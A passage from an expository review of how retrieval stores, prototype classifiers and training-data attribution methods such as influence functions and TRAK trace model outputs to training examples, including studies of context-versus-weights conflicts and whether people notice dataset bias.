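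For example, suppose there are 1,000 training images and k is 4. The training images have 4,000 neighbours in total, counting repeats. A stored image that is a neighbour of 40 training images gets 40/4,000 of the draws, or 1%. A stored image that is not a neighbour of any training image is never drawn, no matter how many similar images are in the store.

The training images therefore determine how often the program draws each image from the store. Suppose the store contains equal numbers of male and female surgeons, but the training set has nine male surgeons for each female one. If CLIP tends to match men with men and women with women, the program will draw the male surgeons about nine times as often, even though counting the surgeons in the store would show no skew.

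Blattmann and colleagues used the rule because they wanted the outputs to resemble the training images, and many of the 20 million crops have little in common with them. They also found that they could improve quality by restricting the queries to the stored images with the highest probabilities. Two standard quality scores were best when they kept only the top 1%, which excludes more than 19 million crops as queries, though these can still be retrieved as neighbours. The restriction reduced variety, which rose as they allowed more of the stored images as queries.

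An investigator can correct for the rule by weighting each stored image by its probability. This probability is easy to compute in advance, but the calculation requires the training images, not just the store.

### A language model that looks up sentences

Nobody can say what fraction of the image generator's picture came from the store, but the division is explicit in the language model from *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019). An ordinary language model reads the text so far, called the context, and assigns a probability to every possible next word (or piece of a word, in many models). Khandelwal and colleagues added a store to a trained model of this kind without changing its weights.

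To build the store, they ran the model over a large body of text and saved one entry for every position in it. Each entry's key is the list of 1,024 numbers the network uses to represent the context at that position, and its value is the word that came next. The 103 million words of Wikipedia text in their main experiment produced 103 million entries.

To predict a word, the program represents the new context in the same way and finds the 1,024 entries with the closest keys. Each of them votes for its value, and closer entries get more weight:

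p_kNN(w) is proportional to Σ exp(−dᵢ), summed over the retrieved entries whose value is w

Here dᵢ is the squared distance between the new context and the i-th key. The program then mixes this result with the network's own prediction, p_LM:

p(w) = λ p_kNN(w) + (1 − λ) p_LM(w)

The developers tune the mixing weight λ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the store's share of the next-word probability. The best value was 0.25 when the store held the model's own training text and 0.65 when it held a new kind of text. This amounts to drawing the next word from the stored text 25% or 65% of the time and from the network otherwise.

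For a particular word it can be much larger or smaller. One test passage describes the Natives, a rugby team from New Zealand, and breaks off after "Having made a significant impact on the". The next word is "development". The network alone gave this word a probability of 0.124. The store contained a sentence about the same team's captain, who had "a lasting impact on the development", and this one entry brought p_kNN to 0.998. With λ at 0.25, the calculation is:

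- from the store: 0.25 × 0.998 = 0.250
- from the network: 0.75 × 0.124 = 0.093

The total is 0.343, and the stored text accounts for 73% of it. A reader can look up the sentence responsible, which is about as clear an explanation as any generative model offers. But Khandelwal and colleagues chose the example from cases where the stored text had helped a great deal.

The store also improved predictions overall. Perplexity, the usual measure, is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. Adding the store lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12 on Wikipedia text. A model trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.84 on books, which fell to 20.47 when it could search a store of books. A model trained on books reached 11.89, so the store of books closed about three-fifths of the gap and the weights accounted for the rest.

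Even the store's part of the prediction depends on the network, because the keys are the network's own representations. Khandelwal and colleagues tried keys from different points in the network's last layer with the same stored text. On validation text, the best choice lowered perplexity by 1.9 points, while using the network's final output as the key lowered it by only 0.9. Matching contexts by their exact words, with no learned representation, lowered it by 0.2. Most of the improvement therefore comes from a learned measure of similarity that people can't read, even though they can read the stored sentences.

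### Whether the stored text is needed

Remembering particular sentences seems to explain only part of why a language model does better with a store of its training examples. In *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023) tested this explanation and several others. Adding a store of nearly 150 million entries lowered perplexity from 21.75 to 19.17. They then replaced the store with a small extra output layer, which they trained on the same internal representation that had served as the key. The layer had one list of numbers for each of the 33,000 word pieces in the vocabulary. Perplexity was 20.35, so by their count about 55% of the improvement remained without any retrieval.

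Xu and colleagues also found that replacing the original model's approximate search with an exact one worsened perplexity from 19.17 to 19.74. The entries closest to a context by the network's own measure were therefore not the most useful evidence about the next word. The researchers suspect that the approximate search's errors keep the model from relying too heavily on its training text.

Finally, they mixed the original model with a second one trained until it overfitted the same text. This didn't help, though it should have if simple memorization explained the gains.

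The other 45% of the improvement did depend on the store, and perplexity kept falling almost in a straight line as Xu and colleagues enlarged the store from 5% of its full size to all of it. The explanation in the rugby example is also still true, since the stored sentence supplied 73% of that probability. But an investigator who sees that a sentence contributed most of a prediction may assume that the model would have predicted something else without it, when a few more weights would have provided much of what the store adds.

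Some developers are now replacing such stores with weights. According to *MLP Memory* (2025), a store for the same 103 million words takes up nearly 500 gigabytes even with a small language model. The paper replaces the store with a network trained to imitate the predictions that retrieval would have made. *Memory Decoder* (2025) also replaces the store with a trained module, and reports that retrieval typically gives nonzero probability to only two or three words. This makes the store's predictions easy to read, but the replacement networks imitate those predictions without keeping the sentences they came from.

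### Rare words

Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, found that retrieval from a store predicted rare words less well than the network alone did. They used GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, and split the Wikipedia text so that the test part contained many words that were rare in the store. The store improved perplexity overall, from 17.30 to 15.68. But for words with fewer than about 100,000 entries, retrieval gave the correct word a lower probability on average than the network did, and the shortfall was greatest below 1,000 entries. Khandelwal and colleagues had thought that a store would help most with rare patterns such as names and facts. That would have made it particularly useful for studying small groups, whose few examples a network might otherwise blur together.

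The table shows average probabilities for four of these words. The last column applies the mixing formula to them, with λ at 0.25.

| Correct next word | Entries in the store | p_kNN | p_LM | Share of the final probability from the store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intoxicated | 5 | 0.137 | 0.518 | 8% |
| FreeBSD | 6 | 0.029 | 0.320 | 3% |
| recommendation | 966 | 0.016 | 0.309 | 2% |
| song | 67,141 | 0.525 | 0.421 | 29% |

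The main reason is that the search often misses rare words. For words with fewer than ten entries, the correct word was missing from all 1,024 retrieved entries more than half the time. In one test sentence about FreeBSD, an operating system, the three closest entries predicted "the", "Perl" and "a". Nishida and colleagues found that the entries for a rare word are scattered unevenly and mixed in with those for other words. The compression that makes a large store searchable also distorts rare words' entries more than those of common words.

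Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, found a more favourable result on a different task. They gave models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checked which received the higher probability. For relative clauses with rare words, GPT2-XL chose correctly 41% of the time without a store and 70% with one. With common words, it rose from 89% to 95%, so the store narrowed the gap between rare and common words but did not close it. The two findings are compatible, because a stored sentence can help a model judge the grammar around a rare word without containing that word.

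Liu and Kim also looked at which retrieved sentences helped. Most of the benefit came from sentences with the same grammatical structure, and retrieving by meaning alone helped very little. A person reading the retrieved sentences would probably look for a shared topic and could easily miss the shared grammar that made them useful.

The results on rare words are discouraging for someone looking for bias. A model may hardly use a small group's examples and rely on its weights instead, even when those examples are in the store for anyone to read. Neither study measured groups of people, so this is an extrapolation from the results on words.

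### When the retrieved text and the weights disagree

Most current systems paste the retrieved text into the prompt, and the language model writes an answer. These systems have no λ to set the balance between the documents and the weights. Researchers test which one the model follows by giving it text that contradicts what it learned in training.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 factual questions, each preceded by a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. On this evidence, the output depends almost entirely on the documents.

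But small changes in the procedure gave the weights more influence. When the models answered the question before seeing the false sentence, the share of final answers that agreed with it fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. In the same setting, Llama 4 Maverick gave the false answer for 84.6% of the obscure facts but only 53.8% of the famous ones. When the prompt asked the models to use their own knowledge, between 6% and 71% of the answers still agreed with the false sentence, depending on the model.

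Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found that models did not reliably follow instructions to use only a given passage or only what they had learned in training. When told to answer from the passage alone, every model did worse if the passage contradicted what it had learned. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible contradictory passages than with passages that agreed with its training. When GPT-5.2 had to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, a plausible contradictory passage cut its accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%.

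The 31-point gap seems to conflict with the figures above 97% because the texts were different. Jeripity Venkata's sentences named a wrong but believable person or thing, while Sun and colleagues deliberately made these passages hard to believe.

How much of an answer comes from the documents therefore depends on the fact, the wording of the prompt and how believable the text is, and a user usually can't tell from the answer. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes two answers that faithfully repeated a forum joke and a satirical article, although the model could have answered correctly from its weights. Nothing in the answers revealed the conflict. The paper's tests keep the question fixed and change only the supplied facts, so any change in the score must come from them. Reading a document isn't enough to tell whether the model used it, but an investigator can check a single answer in the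 same way, by altering the document and asking again.

### "This looks like that"

All of these systems rely on a network to measure similarity. The most direct evidence on whether people would agree with its measurements comes from image classifiers. ProtoPNet, the best-known design, explains its decisions in the form "this looks like that", matching part of the new image to part of a training image. For a bird, it might highlight the head and show a similar head from a training photograph. Although these classifiers are not generative models, they search for similar examples in much the same way.

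ProtoPNet learns a set of prototypes for each class. At the end of training, it replaces each one with the code of the closest patch from a training image of that class, so that a person can look at it. It then compares each prototype with every part of a new image and computes a similarity score:

score = log[(d + 1) / (d + ε)]

Here d is the distance between the two codes, and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score from becoming infinite. The score is high when the codes are close and near zero when they are far apart. The highest scores for each prototype determine the class.

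This explains something only if patches that the network scores as similar also look similar to a person, and vice versa. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) gives counterexamples in both directions, using a standard set of photographs of 200 bird species.

In their first experiment, they altered a new photograph of a bird by adding noise calculated to mislead the network but too faint for a person to see. Before the change, the network matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head in the photograph. Afterwards, it matched the same prototype to the bird's stomach, with an even higher score. It still named the species correctly, so checking only its answers would not have revealed the mismatch.

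The second experiment is more relevant to dataset bias and needed no calculated noise. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random and saved all their training photographs as heavily compressed JPEG files. Compression leaves traces that people barely notice, and here they became a spurious signal for those species. After training, a compressed test photograph scored high against a prototype that looked like a sensible match. The uncompressed version scored far lower, although the two look almost identical. The classifier was also less accurate without the compression.

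So the network had partly learned to recognize the compression, while its explanations still showed birds. A person looking at the matched patches would see one bird's wing next to another's and have no reason to suspect a fault in the dataset. The examples were real training images that contained the spurious signal, but nothing drew attention to it.

Hoffmann and colleagues presented their paper as a call for caution. They did not dispute that prototypes are useful in general, and they noted that certain training methods make the network more robust but somewhat less accurate. They also chose a flaw that people can hardly see, so a skew in something visible, such as the background of a photograph, might be much easier to spot.

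Later work has not removed the problem. A review of such classifiers, *This looks like what?* (2025), reprints a case in which the network gave similarity scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to prototypes that may look quite different to people. It describes the gap between the network's similarity and human similarity as unresolved. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) reports a new design whose prototypes are on average 17% closer to the new image than those of the best earlier method, across five datasets. But it measured closeness with two automatic scores that approximate human perception, because a study with people was not feasible. A prototype that looks more like the image also makes the explanation more plausible but not necessarily more faithful, since the compressed photographs had convincing matches too.

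How much the objection applies to generative models depends on how they choose their examples. The Exemplar VAE draws its exemplar at random, so the log of draws involves no judgement of similarity, but exemplar shares and every retrieval system described here do involve one. A generator is easier to check than a classifier in one respect, because a person can compare the output with the exemplar side by side, though they would still miss a feature as faint as JPEG compression.

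### Whether a partly readable model is better than none

People who favour stored examples can accept all of this and still argue that a partly readable model is more readable than one with no store. Anyone can look up the source of the rugby prediction, and the WikiArt swap changed the model's output predictably. Blattmann and colleagues argue similarly when they contrast the discernible effect of retrieved images with the obscure effect of training images.

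The reply is more convincing when a model also reports how much it leaves unexplained. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, built a language model called PRISM that does this. It is a generator, but it borrows its method from the prototype classifiers. An ordinary language model ends by turning a list of numbers, z, into a score for every possible next word. PRISM first approximates z with a few learned prototypes:

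z = a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + r

Each p is a prototype, and each a is a positive number that measures how strongly its prototype applies. The remainder r is what the prototypes don't capture. Because the last step of the model is linear, each word's score is exactly the sum of one contribution from each prototype and one from r. If r contributes most of the score, the prototypes explain little of that prediction.

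This reduced performance little, if at all. Versions with 130 million to 1.6 billion weights either beat comparable ordinary models or came within 2.5 percentage points of their average accuracy. Ley and colleagues could also suppress an unwanted behaviour by turning down a prototype, without retraining the model or measurably reducing the quality of its text.

Each of PRISM's prototypes, however, is the centre of a cluster of similar contexts in the training text rather than a stored sentence, and a person interprets it by reading the contexts closest to it. A standard network still computes z, so a small r means that the prototypes account for the final step, but it doesn't explain how the network arrived at z.

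The value of a partly readable model therefore depends on whether its readers know which part they are reading. They can tell from λ in the language model with a store, and from the remainder in PRISM. The retrieval-augmented image generator has no equivalent, and the JPEG experiment illustrates how a person could then mistake the visible examples for the whole explanation and be worse off than someone who had no examples and knew it. The defenders' reply also assumes that a model without a store would give readers nothing to read, which is true only if nobody can trace a weight-only model's outputs to its training data.

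## The case that weight-only models can also be traced to their training data

A weight-only model can run without its training data, but if the data still exist, researchers can work out afterwards which training examples influenced an output. On this view, the two kinds of model differ only in how much computation tracing takes and how accurate it is. An exemplar-based model can log a source with almost no extra computation, while a weight-only model needs a long calculation that may give the wrong answer.

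### Retraining as the standard of proof

The most direct way to find out whether a training image mattered is to take it out, train a new model on the rest, and see what changes. Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023), in *The Journey, Not the Destination*, start from this comparison. The influence of a training image xₙ on a generated image x is

f(x, model trained on all the data) − f(x, model trained without xₙ)

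Here f is the quantity the investigator wants to explain, such as the probability the model gives to x. If removing xₙ lowers that probability, xₙ has a positive influence, whether or not xₙ resembles x. An explanation based on this comparison is faithful as well as plausible.

It also takes a lot of computation, because scoring every image in a set of 50,000 this way would mean training 50,000 new models. Leaving out many images at a time reduces that number, but *Diffusion Attribution Score* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2024) still puts it in the thousands. Training is also partly random, so researchers usually train several copies of each model and average the results.

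The choice of f can also mislead. For diffusion models, researchers often use the training loss, which measures how far the network's estimate of the noise in an image is from the true noise. Lin and colleagues point out that two models' estimates can be equally far from the true noise but in different directions. Their losses are then almost the same, so the missing image seems to have had no effect, even though the models behave differently. Lin and colleagues compare the two models' noise estimates directly instead.

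Removing one image at a time is a poor way to find bias. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 nearly identical photographs of male surgeons. Removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each gets a score near zero, even though together they may be why the model generates men. To test for this kind of skew, an investigator has to remove the whole group.

In *Attributing How, Not Just Which*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with paintings in two styles, ukiyo-e and post-impressionism. They retrained an image generator without one of the styles, and separately without the same number of randomly chosen paintings. Compared with random removal, removing a style worsened the network's noise estimates more for new paintings in that style than for paintings in the other. This is unsurprising, but the same design could measure how much a model depends on any group that an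 investigator can label.

### Influence functions and TRAK

Influence functions estimate the result of retraining without doing it. The estimate is

influence of xₙ on x ≈ ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(xₙ)

Papers differ on the formula's sign and on whether to scale it by the size of the dataset. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient ∇L(xₙ) has one number per weight, which describes how the loss on xₙ changes as that weight changes. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the total loss curves around the trained weights. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of H estimates how far the weights would move if xₙ were missing from the training data. ∇f(x) then converts this movement into a change in f.

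For example, suppose a model has a single weight, w, and its training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. Training minimizes the sum of ½(w − xₙ)², which sets w to the average of the numbers, 4. To estimate what w would be without the 10, we divide that example's gradient, 4 − 10 = −6, by H, which is 4 because each of the four examples contributes 1. The estimated change is −1.5, so w should fall to 2.5. The average of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the actual change is −2, and the estimated change has the right direction but is a quarter too small. With 50,000 numbers, it would be too small by one part in 50,000.

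The method is much harder to apply to neural networks. H has a row and a column for every weight, so for an image generator with 35.7 million weights, small by current standards, it has more than a thousand trillion entries. The theory also assumes one best solution, as in averaging, but a network has many. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, note that inverting H is numerically unstable for deep networks.

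TRAK, a method from 2023, avoids H by treating the trained network as if it were linear in its weights. Georgiev and colleagues explain that this is reasonable when training proceeds in small steps, because the network then changes much as a linear model would. The program computes a gradient for every training image and uses a random projection to compress it from millions of numbers to a few thousand. In its simplest form, the score is

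φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(xₙ)

where φ is a compressed gradient and Φ is the table of compressed gradients for all the training images. The matrix ΦᵀΦ takes the place of H. With gradients of 4,096 numbers, it has about 17 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle. The program repeats the calculation for several separately trained models and averages the scores.

### Checking the estimates

An estimate is only useful if it agrees with retraining, and the usual test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers draw random halves of the training set, train new models on each half, and record f for the output they want to explain. They also predict f for each half by adding up the attribution scores of its images. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and recorded values of f. It is 100% if the predictions rank all the halves correctly and about 0 if they are no better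 than guessing.

The check requires retraining, though researchers can reuse the same models for every method they compare. In *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained three models on each of 64 random halves of the training data, or 192 models per dataset.

### Tracing images from diffusion models

Georgiev and colleagues were among the first to apply TRAK to diffusion models. They traced each denoising step separately because different features of a picture form at different times. The process has 1,000 steps, numbered in descending order. For one generated picture of a horse, they stopped the process at various steps and finished it many times from each. The share of finished pictures that contained a horse rose rapidly between steps 650 and 500, and the highest-scoring training images began to show horses at around step 575. Georgiev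 and colleagues could also limit the calculation to one region of a picture, so an investigator could in principle trace a generated nurse's face separately from the uniform.

To check the scores, they removed the 200, 500 or 1,000 most influential images for a given picture and retrained the model. This changed the model's outputs more than removing the most similar images, measured by either pixels or CLIP codes. The images that most resemble an output are therefore not always the ones that influence it most.

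Zheng and colleagues then found that methods with a weaker justification could work better. Their variant, D-TRAK, replaces the loss in TRAK's gradients with the squared size of the network's noise estimate, which doesn't depend on whether the estimate is correct. On generated images from a model trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, this raised the LDS from 15.46% to 23.94%. A version based on a bound on the image's probability, which sounds better founded than either, reached only 5.80%. Zheng and colleagues said they could not satisfactorily explain D-TRAK's success. Lin and colleagues later explained it partly by noting that the squared size leaves the true data out of the comparison, so it comes closer to comparing the two models directly.

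Zhao and colleagues' method doesn't use the model's weights at all. It works in four steps:

1. The program adds noise to the generated picture at five different levels.
2. It cuts out a patch around every pixel and compares it with every patch in the training images, using the same bell curve as the Parzen window.
3. It divides each training patch's result by the total over all patches, which gives something like an exemplar share for that patch.
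4. For each training image, it adds up the shares of the 100 best patches at each position, then combines the totals over all positions and noise levels.

The table shows the LDS for generated images. CelebA is a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces.

| Method | Uses the model's weights | 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | Full CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of CLIP codes | No | 4.01% | 1.69% | 3.03% |
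| TRAK | Yes | 5.78% | 2.20% | 7.02% |
| Patch comparison (Zhao and colleagues) | No | 15.91% | 7.41% | 13.92% |
| D-TRAK (Zheng and colleagues) | Yes | 18.82% | 11.05% | 16.84% |

The patch method performs almost as well as D-TRAK and far better than CLIP. Its lead over TRAK is less certain because TRAK improves with more computation. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on the same 5,000 images, averaging over 1,000 noise levels instead of 10 raised TRAK's LDS from 5.14% to 15.46%, about the same as the patch method's score.

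Zhao and colleagues also removed the 1,000 highest-scoring training images for each of 60 generated pictures, retrained, and generated the picture again from the same random seed. For CelebA, the median pixel distance between the old and new pictures was 14.38 with their method, 13.18 with D-TRAK and 10.30 with CLIP. When they compared the pictures by CLIP codes instead, D-TRAK's removals had a slightly larger effect.

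All the scores in the table are low. At 7% or 11%, a method's predictions are only weakly related to what happens after retraining, although randomness in the retrained models may explain part of the shortfall. The patch method isn't fully independent of trained models, because Zhao and colleagues chose the patch sizes that gave the best LDS on separate test images.

This method also gives the same answer for every model trained on the same data. Zhao and colleagues call the result a "principled guess" and say it rests on "perceived similarity" rather than "parametric causality". They found that the scores stayed consistent across different networks, which suggests that models trained on the same images use them in similar ways. But if one model exaggerated a skew in its data and another did not, the method could not reveal the difference.

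### Tracing one feature at a time

A single score for a whole picture can hide the source of a particular feature. Zhang and colleagues showed this by training a generator on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles. They had it produce red triangles, a combination absent from its training data, and traced the shape and the colour separately. D-TRAK was nearly perfect at finding red training images, but only 1% of its top ten were triangles. Someone relying on it would conclude that the training triangles contributed almost nothing to the triangle in the output.

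Zhang and colleagues' method runs the network twice on the same noisy image, changing only the instruction for one feature, for example from "triangle" to "circle". The difference in the network's internal activity between the two runs is its response to that feature. They record how the strength and direction of this response change during denoising, then look for training images that produce a similar pattern. On average, 92% of the ten highest-ranked images had the right shape when they traced shape, and 94% had the right colour when they traced colour.

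In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues relabelled some of the animals in a set of small photographs as plants. They trained a generator on the altered set, had it produce "plants", and traced the results to training images. When the relabelled animals were the correct answer, they made up 38% of the top five images with the new method, 36% with D-TRAK and 22% with TRAK. A simpler way of comparing the same response patterns, tried as a side experiment, reached 53%. Attribution can therefore lead an investigator to some of the wrong labels, though in this test most of the top five were usually other images.

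These percentages measure whether the highest-ranked images contain the right feature, not whether removing them would change the output. Zhang and colleagues deliberately avoided the LDS. They argue that when a feature is common, a random half of the data still contains plenty of examples of it, so retraining barely changes the output and a good method scores poorly. This criticism is fair, and it applies to any bias that involves a large group. But precision is not a substitute, because a training image can contain a triangle without having influenced the generated image. Zhang and colleagues did remove their highest-ranked paintings and retrain, and the models changed more than after random removals, but they did not test the rival methods this way. They acknowledge that their score does not measure the effect of retraining.

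### The closest relative of the Exemplar VAE

An ordinary variational autoencoder (VAE) has the same kind of encoder and decoder as the Exemplar VAE but does not store its training examples, so it is the natural model for comparison. *Understanding Instance-based Interpretability of Variational Auto-Encoders* (Kong and Chaudhuri, 2021) extended influence estimates to VAEs.

A fair comparison would train both models on the same digits, remove the same training images from each, and check which model's attributions better predict the resulting change. In the Exemplar VAE, deleting a digit from the store after training leaves the weights unchanged, and the exemplar shares give the effect. Deleting it before training also changes the encoder and decoder, which neither the shares nor the log of draws covers. Tracing that effect requires retraining or an influence estimate, just as it does for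 a weight-only model.

### A language model with an index of its training text

Influence functions become impractical for language models with billions of weights and trillions of words of training text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a search used instead for Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights from Guide Labs. A separate text-encoding model first turned each of about 11 billion short chunks of training text into a code of 1,024 numbers. When Steerling writes a passage, a program averages the model's internal representation of that passage, and a small network translates the average into the same kind of code. The program then returns the training chunks with the closest codes.

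This resembles the lookup in Khandelwal and colleagues' language model, but it happens after the text is written, so Steerling would write the same words without the index. Madsen and colleagues call the search "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". They expect it to work well for Steerling because the model learned to represent text through more than 33,000 named concepts, which should place passages on related subjects close together.

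When 1,000 chunks from the index were used as queries, the search returned the chunk itself among the first ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that the search rarely fails to find an entry, even though the index compresses each code from 4,096 bytes to 64. But the queries were already in the index, so the test doesn't cover the translation from Steerling's internal representation. It also doesn't measure whether the retrieved text influenced anything Steerling wrote.

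The index takes up 808 gigabytes. To make a weight-only model traceable in this way, its developer has to keep something much like a store of training examples, even though the model never uses it to generate text.

### Whether weights amount to stored examples

There is also a theoretical argument that weight-only models behave like exemplar-based ones whether or not anyone keeps the data. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, considers a network that learns by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in many small steps. Each step is a sum of contributions from the training examples, and each contribution slightly changes the network's output for any new input x. Adding up these changes over the whole training run gives

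y(x) ≈ y₀(x) + Σₙ aₙ K(x, xₙ)

Here y₀(x) is the output before training. K(x, xₙ), which Domingos calls the path kernel, sums over the training run how similarly the network's outputs for x and xₙ responded to changes in the weights. The coefficient aₙ reflects how sensitive the loss was to changes in the output on xₙ.

The formula has the form of a kernel machine, an older kind of model that stores its examples and combines them according to their similarity to the input. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022), which discusses the theorem, explains that people regard kernel machines as interpretable because the closest examples are responsible for the output. If the theorem carried this property over to neural networks, every weight-only model would have a hidden store of training examples.

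However, the same discussion notes that people usually choose a kernel machine's similarity measure in advance. The path kernel comes from the network's own training, so two images can be close by this measure for reasons no person would recognize. An ordinary kernel machine also has one fixed coefficient for each example, whereas Domingos defines aₙ as an average over the training run, weighted by the similarity between x and xₙ at each moment. Because aₙ changes with every new input, no fixed list of examples and coefficients can replace the network. The formula also describes a single training run. Without xₙ, the weights would have taken a different path, which would have changed the other examples' contributions too, so aₙK(x, xₙ) does not measure the effect of retraining without xₙ.

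Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, make and test a narrower claim. The exact formula for denoising whole images, described earlier, can only reproduce the training set, yet trained networks produce new pictures. They attribute the new pictures to two limits on convolutional networks, which process an image through small sliding windows. Each output pixel depends only on its surroundings, and the network treats a patch the same way wherever it appears. They derived a formula for the best possible denoising under these limits. Like Qiu and colleagues' method, it takes a weighted average of training patches, but it uses only their centre pixels and estimates one pixel at a time. Neighbouring pixels can draw on different training images, so the result is a mosaic of patches.

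They adjusted one setting that varies over the denoising process, then compared the formula's pictures with those of trained networks using r², which is 1 for a perfect match.

| Networks | Training images | Median r² |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution only | CIFAR-10 | 0.95 |
| Convolution only | Fashion-MNIST | 0.94 |
| Convolution only | MNIST | 0.94 |
| Convolution only | CelebA | 0.96 |
| With attention | CIFAR-10 | about 0.77 |

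A formula that uses only training patches predicts almost exactly what the convolution-only networks will generate, which is the best evidence that a weight-only model can act like an exemplar-based one. An investigator could use the formula to trace each pixel to training patches, much as Lu and colleagues did with their log of copied pixels. The trace would be less clear-cut, because each pixel is a blend of many patches rather than a copy of one.

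The match is weaker for networks with attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of a picture affect one another. Kamb and Ganguli suggest that attention helps turn a mosaic of patches into a coherent object. Most large image generators use attention, so the theory probably explains them less well than the small networks it fits best.

The patch-based methods of 2025 and 2026 build on this line of work. Zhao and colleagues took their patch comparison directly from Kamb and Ganguli's formula, and their results show its limits for tracing. On CIFAR-10, the formula matches the pictures some networks generate with an r² of 0.95, while the attribution scores derived from it reach an LDS of only 7.41%. These figures come from different networks and measure different things, but a formula can evidently predict a picture well without predicting well what would happen if half of the training images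 were missing.

### Advantages that a store keeps

Someone who prefers stored examples can answer that an estimate is a poor substitute for an exemplar-based model's log of its draws. Attribution methods can disagree widely: for the same triangles, D-TRAK's figure was 1% and Zhang and colleagues' was 92%. A user also can't detect a bad ranking by looking at it, because similar-looking images may have less influence than others, as Georgiev and colleagues' removal tests show.

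Another difficulty is that many developers don't release their models' weights, so people outside the company can't use influence functions or TRAK. *Training Data Attribution for Image Generation using Ontology-Aligned Knowledge Graphs* (Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't need the weights. A language model that accepts images lists each picture's attributes, such as the pattern and material of a dress. The method then ranks training images by how many attributes they share with the generated one. A person can read the shared attributes, which is an advantage over a bare similarity score, but they don't prove that a training image influenced the generated one.

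*FrED* (Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues, 2026) combines the similarity of image codes with historical records about paintings and artists. It reports that this predicts the results of retraining better than similarity alone and comes close to methods that use the weights. Its formula favours rare training images so that common ones don't dominate the ranking. Someone looking for bias by counting the groups among the top-ranked images could therefore overestimate a small group's role.

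Even these methods need the training images, which developers may withhold or delete. The developer of an exemplar-based model can also keep its stored examples private, but can't delete them and still run the model as designed.

Exemplar shares also make it easier to study groups of examples, because they add up. If a store contains 1,000 photographs of male surgeons, an investigator can sum their shares in an output and calculate the effect of deleting all of them from the store. The result is exact as long as the weights stay fixed and the program can compute the shares accurately, but it leaves out whatever the decoder learned from those photographs during training. Influence scores for a neural network are not guaranteed to add up this way, so researchers have to retrain without the group to be sure of its effect.

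## Whether people notice a bias by looking at examples

When Norouzi and colleagues suggested that stored exemplars may help people discover bias, they assumed that someone who looks at a biased set of examples can see what is wrong with it. The studies described here tested this assumption with classifiers rather than exemplar-based generators. Participants saw a classifier's training data, or the training examples behind its decisions. The results should still be informative, because someone browsing a generator's stored examples also has to spot a pattern in many pictures or sentences.

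### Faces and photographs

Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar ran the most direct test in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025). They showed 769 people the training images for a prototype classifier that recognizes facial expressions. In one version, all the happy faces were white and all the unhappy faces were Black. In another, every face was white. They then asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally.

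Most participants noticed no bias, according to Penn State's account of the study, *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*. Participants usually began to suspect bias only after seeing the system make more mistakes with Black faces than with white ones. In the last of the three experiments, which had equal numbers of Black and white participants, Black participants were more likely than white participants to notice the bias, often only when the unhappy faces were the Black ones.

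The question was about the system's fairness, so some people may have noticed the pattern in the faces without concluding that it would affect how the system worked. The participants were also members of the public, and nobody had asked them to audit a dataset. Even so, the skew was extremely obvious, and most people who saw the examples did not report a problem.

Subtler differences are even harder for people to notice. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), 20 volunteers studied sample images from three large photograph collections, then guessed which collection each of 100 new images came from. Eighteen of them scored between 40% and 50%, and two scored higher. Random guessing would score 33.3%, and a neural network scored 84.7%. The volunteers did find some simple cues, such as the white backgrounds common in one collection.

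However, the volunteers may not have missed anything important. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) objects that researchers have rarely examined whether a network's high score on this task reflects meaningful differences in content. If the network relies partly on technical traces, such as those left by image compression, its lead over the volunteers is weak evidence of how well people can notice, for example, that a collection shows few women.

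### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

To find out whether explanations reveal a bias, researchers need a model whose bias they already know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, made such models by planting spurious signals in the training images of classifiers. One of the classifiers estimated a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. They added one of three signals to the training images of a single class, such as children before puberty:

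- a small text tag with the name of a hospital
- a pattern of vertical stripes
- a slight blur in the background

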